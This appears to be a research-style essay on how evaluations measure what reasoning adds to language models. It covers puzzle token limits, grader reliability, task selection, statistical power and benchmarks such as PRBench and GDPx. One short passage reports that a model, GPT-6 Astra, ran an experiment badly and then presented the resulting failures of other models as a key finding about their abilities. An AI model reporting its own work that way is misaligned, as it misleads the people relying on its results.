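Writing out a full solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for twelve and 81,910 for thirteen. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they could not write out a full solution for thirteen disks or more, however well they reasoned.

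The river puzzle had a worse flaw, because some of the versions tested were impossible to solve. Actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat that holds *k* people, where *k* is 3 or less, can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs. The Apple researchers also tested larger groups with the same boat and counted the models' failures as failures of reasoning.

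Lawsen also noticed that the instructions for a block-stacking puzzle didn't match the grading. The prompt was to find the shortest solution, which can be extremely hard, but the checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions might have spent its effort on a harder problem than the one being graded. The same could happen in a test of professional work if the instructions call for a brief memo but the rubric gives points for completeness.

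In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than twelve disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, and point out that the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. Reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, though an eight-disk solution takes only 4% of the token limit. The first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. In the river puzzle, models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. But stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move, so the token limit cannot account for these failures.

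Lawsen found that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, could write a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. The test had too few trials for reliable statistics, and the program is a textbook exercise. The result shows that the models knew the method, not that they could work through every move themselves. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method in the prompt didn't improve their performance. Together, these results suggest that the models knew what to do but made mistakes carrying it out.

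Even rare errors can make a model's performance appear to collapse on long puzzles. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that randomness in the model's choice of words causes the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed it. But a model without randomness still makes mistakes, so their test doesn't rule out an accumulation of rare errors. Such errors can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its training data contained fewer examples of the river puzzle.

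Models from early 2025 gained most from reasoning on puzzles of medium difficulty and could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools. The case that this reflects a fundamental limit is weak, particularly since greater reasoning effort later helped GPT-5.4 so much with long spatial puzzles. Such a limit would also matter less at work, where an accountant would use a spreadsheet, than in a test that deliberately excluded such tools. Because the benefit of reasoning varies with difficulty, a test made up mostly of very easy and very hard tasks could show no benefit even if the benefit on tasks of medium difficulty is large.

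Both people and models still make mistakes when setting token limits. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

### Criteria, graders and length

Researchers have no program that checks every step of professional work, so they usually grade it with rubrics. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, has an unusually large set of them. For this test, 182 professionals wrote 600 questions on finance and 500 on law, many based on what their clients ask. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10, so a response can lose points, for example, for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Other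 experts who reviewed the rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

A small reasoning model, o4-mini, did the grading. On 101 tasks, its agreement with human experts was 0.603 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.589 between two experts. If two graders would agree on half of the criteria by chance, a kappa of 0.6 means that they actually agree on about 80%:

0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

So the model was about as good a grader as a second expert would have been, by this measure. But 20% disagreement is a lot when the effect of interest is a few points. Suppose a grader judges 90% of criteria correctly, whether or not the response meets them. A response that truly meets a share *p* of its criteria then gets an average score of

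0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p

and a true gain of five points shows up as four. Random errors like these shrink every difference but don't reverse any.

Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are more dangerous than random ones, and they can occur even when kappa is good. A grader could agree with experts 80% of the time and still give most of its undeserved credit to one style of answer. OpenAI makes both PRBench's grader, o4-mini, and GPT-5, which came first on the benchmark or second only to GPT-5 Pro. This isn't evidence of favouritism, but the published agreement figures can't rule it out. GDPval's automatic grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

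Longer answers are the most obvious way for a model's style to raise its score undeservedly, and this may have happened with the smaller standard Qwen3 model in ProfBench. Length didn't determine the results in PRBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models, and Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude's finance score with much shorter answers. PRBench's negative weights may have helped, because answers can lose points for padding.

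Researchers can adjust scores for length afterwards, but this may remove a real benefit of reasoning from the score. If reasoning helps a model identify two more risks, its memo will be two paragraphs longer for a good reason. Setting a word limit in the instructions is fairer because both versions of the model must then fit their most important points into the same space.

Access to tools can matter as much as any of these factors. Web search raised o3's score on PRBench's hardest legal questions from 0.352 to 0.398 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the hardest finance questions from 0.266 to 0.207. These figures come from a single run, but both changes are larger than most of the gains from thinking mode in ProfBench. If a test gave search to only one of the two kinds of model, readers could easily mistake the effect of search for an effect of reasoning.

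PRBench's main comparison ranks 20 different models without testing any of them both with and without reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Akyürek and colleagues set several of the reasoning models to high effort. If a model failed to return a response in four attempts, they lowered the effort for the fifth, so a few of the results labeled "high" may come from lower effort.

### Choosing tasks by the models' own scores

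The best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law on the full PRBench, but only 0.39 and 0.37 on its "Hard" subsets. Akyürek and colleagues formed these subsets from the half of the questions on which the tested models had the lowest average scores. This selection partly explains the low scores, so they are a poor measure of how far models are from professional competence.

Selecting tasks this way can also make reasoning appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing any of 100 tasks, with or without reasoning. A researcher runs the tasks with reasoning off, keeps the 50 or so that the model failed, and runs those again with reasoning on. About 25 of them now pass. Reasoning seems to have raised the pass rate from zero to 50%, but a second run with reasoning off would have produced about the same result. PRBench avoids this extreme version of the problem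 by averaging over many models, but a researcher who used its hard subset to compare a model with reasoning on and off should reselect the tasks using other models' scores.

The design of Madur's study of moral dilemmas may have slightly affected its result. Without thinking, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 dilemmas. On those 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 out of 10 without thinking to 6.7 with it. Madur cautiously interprets this as a sign that reasoning narrows disagreement, but some of the original disagreements were probably flukes that would have disappeared on a second attempt even without thinking. Over all 100 dilemmas, agreement barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

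### How many tasks a small gain requires

Even a fair comparison can be too small to detect the gains that researchers typically report. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.3 points from thinking on ProfBench's 40 public tasks. The gain will have been larger on some tasks than on others. Suppose that these differences between the "on" and "off" scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is an assumed figure. The uncertainty in the average gain is then

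95% margin = 1.96 × 15 ÷ √40 ≈ 4.6 points

The true gain on work of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from −2.3 to 6.9 points, so the result can't be told from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.3 points, a researcher would need

tasks = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 15 ÷ 2.3)² ≈ 333

The 1.96 limits the chance of mistaking luck for a gain, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gain at 80%. Halving the gain that a test should be able to detect quadruples the number of tasks it needs.

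This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that thinking probably helped Claude on the 40 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each task 16 times, which is enough to establish that Claude's average on those tasks rose, but not that it would rise on the next 40 memos a bank might request. More runs can remove the luck in individual attempts but not the real variation between tasks. If the 15 points combined a spread of 12 between tasks with 9 from luck (12² + 9² = 15²), even unlimited runs would reduce the margin only from 4.6 to 3.7 points. Past a certain point, money is better spent on new tasks than on more runs.

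Results for a single profession are even less certain. With ten tasks in a field, the margin of error is more than nine points, far larger than the 1.9 points that DeepSeek V3.1 lost in finance or the 3.9 it gained in chemistry. PRBench's 1,100 questions would bring the margin below one point if their scores varied by the same amount. Running the same models on PRBench with reasoning on and off would be enough to determine whether reasoning improves results on questions of its kind.

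### Tests that nearly every model fails

Leading models still score very low on some of the newest professional benchmarks, but a low score can't show that reasoning has contributed little. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The best model scored 12% at launch on 2 November 2026, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law.

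A test can't rank models that all score zero. One model may write a useless contract and another a contract that a lawyer could repair in an hour, but both get the same score. Perfect scores cause the same problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the month-end accounts, so extra reasoning could not improve its score.

The 12% also depends on how hard Kan and colleagues meant the tasks to be. They wanted to challenge the best models, and they describe the expertise needed to write tasks that those models solve less than a fifth of the time. Safety filters also lowered the scores of models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so some failures did not reflect a lack of skill. The ranking soon changed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November, and puts the size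 of the benchmark at 206 tasks.

The choice of fields also affects the average. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of AI agents, for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. GDPx instead covers fields where its makers expect AI to be most valuable, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. If reasoning added ten points in chip design and nothing in real estate, the average gain on a benchmark split evenly between them would be five points, which doesn't match the gain in either field.

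Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and held them to the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could now usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means that the test can lose a task because a model succeeds at it.

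*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Pass-or-fail scoring would therefore have given all six a zero. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Both are reasoning models, so their results don't show what reasoning contributed.

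Epoch AI's tasks also leave more for the model to work out than most benchmarks do. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. GDPval's instructions specify nearly everything, so its results can't show whether more reasoning helps a model infer what a client wants but hasn't said.

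### A test that would isolate reasoning

A better test would use a model whose reasoning can be turned off completely, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, and change only that setting. The model would get the same files, tools and word limit with reasoning on or off, and the token limit would be far above what it needs in either case. The researchers would report any unfinished responses separately. They would also check how much reasoning the model wrote into its reports when the setting was off.

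Two further conditions would help explain a gain. In one, the model works with reasoning off but writes a plan before the report, and graders see only the report. If this does as well as the reasoning mode, the benefit comes from writing things down first and not from the special training. In the other, reasoning is also off, and the money it would have cost goes to revising the draft. A buyer could then see whether reasoning is a better use of the money than revision.

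The tasks should come from a firm's past work, and the researchers should choose them before seeing how the tested models perform. They could try the tasks on an unrelated model first and drop those that are hopeless or trivial. Each task would have two versions of the instructions, a complete one and the client's original. Suppose reasoning raises the average score from 70 to 72 with complete instructions and from 50 to 58 with the client's. The six-point difference between those gains would be direct evidence of how much more reasoning helps with the messy tasks that professionals most often face.

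Graders should not see a report's reasoning trace or know which setting produced it. If a model does most of the grading, it should come from a company whose models are not in the test, and experts should regrade a sample from each setting to look for errors that favour one setting. The researchers should name their main measure in advance, compare the settings on the same tasks, and publish both the share of criteria met and the pass rate.

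Such a test would be expensive. Running 350 tasks with two sets of instructions, two reasoning settings and two attempts at each would produce 2,800 reports to grade, not counting the extra conditions. Experts took more than an hour per comparison in GDPval. Even at one hour per report, having experts check one report in ten would take 280 hours. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could run the full version on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, because customers can't turn reasoning off in those models.

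A firm can run a smaller version at the effort levels it can actually buy. With 40 past files and the same assumed spread of 15 points, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 6.6 points:

2.8 × 15 ÷ √40 ≈ 6.6

The test would often miss a gain of two or three points. That may not matter to a firm that would pay for higher effort only if the gain were large, but a result of "no significant difference" would not prove that the extra reasoning does nothing.
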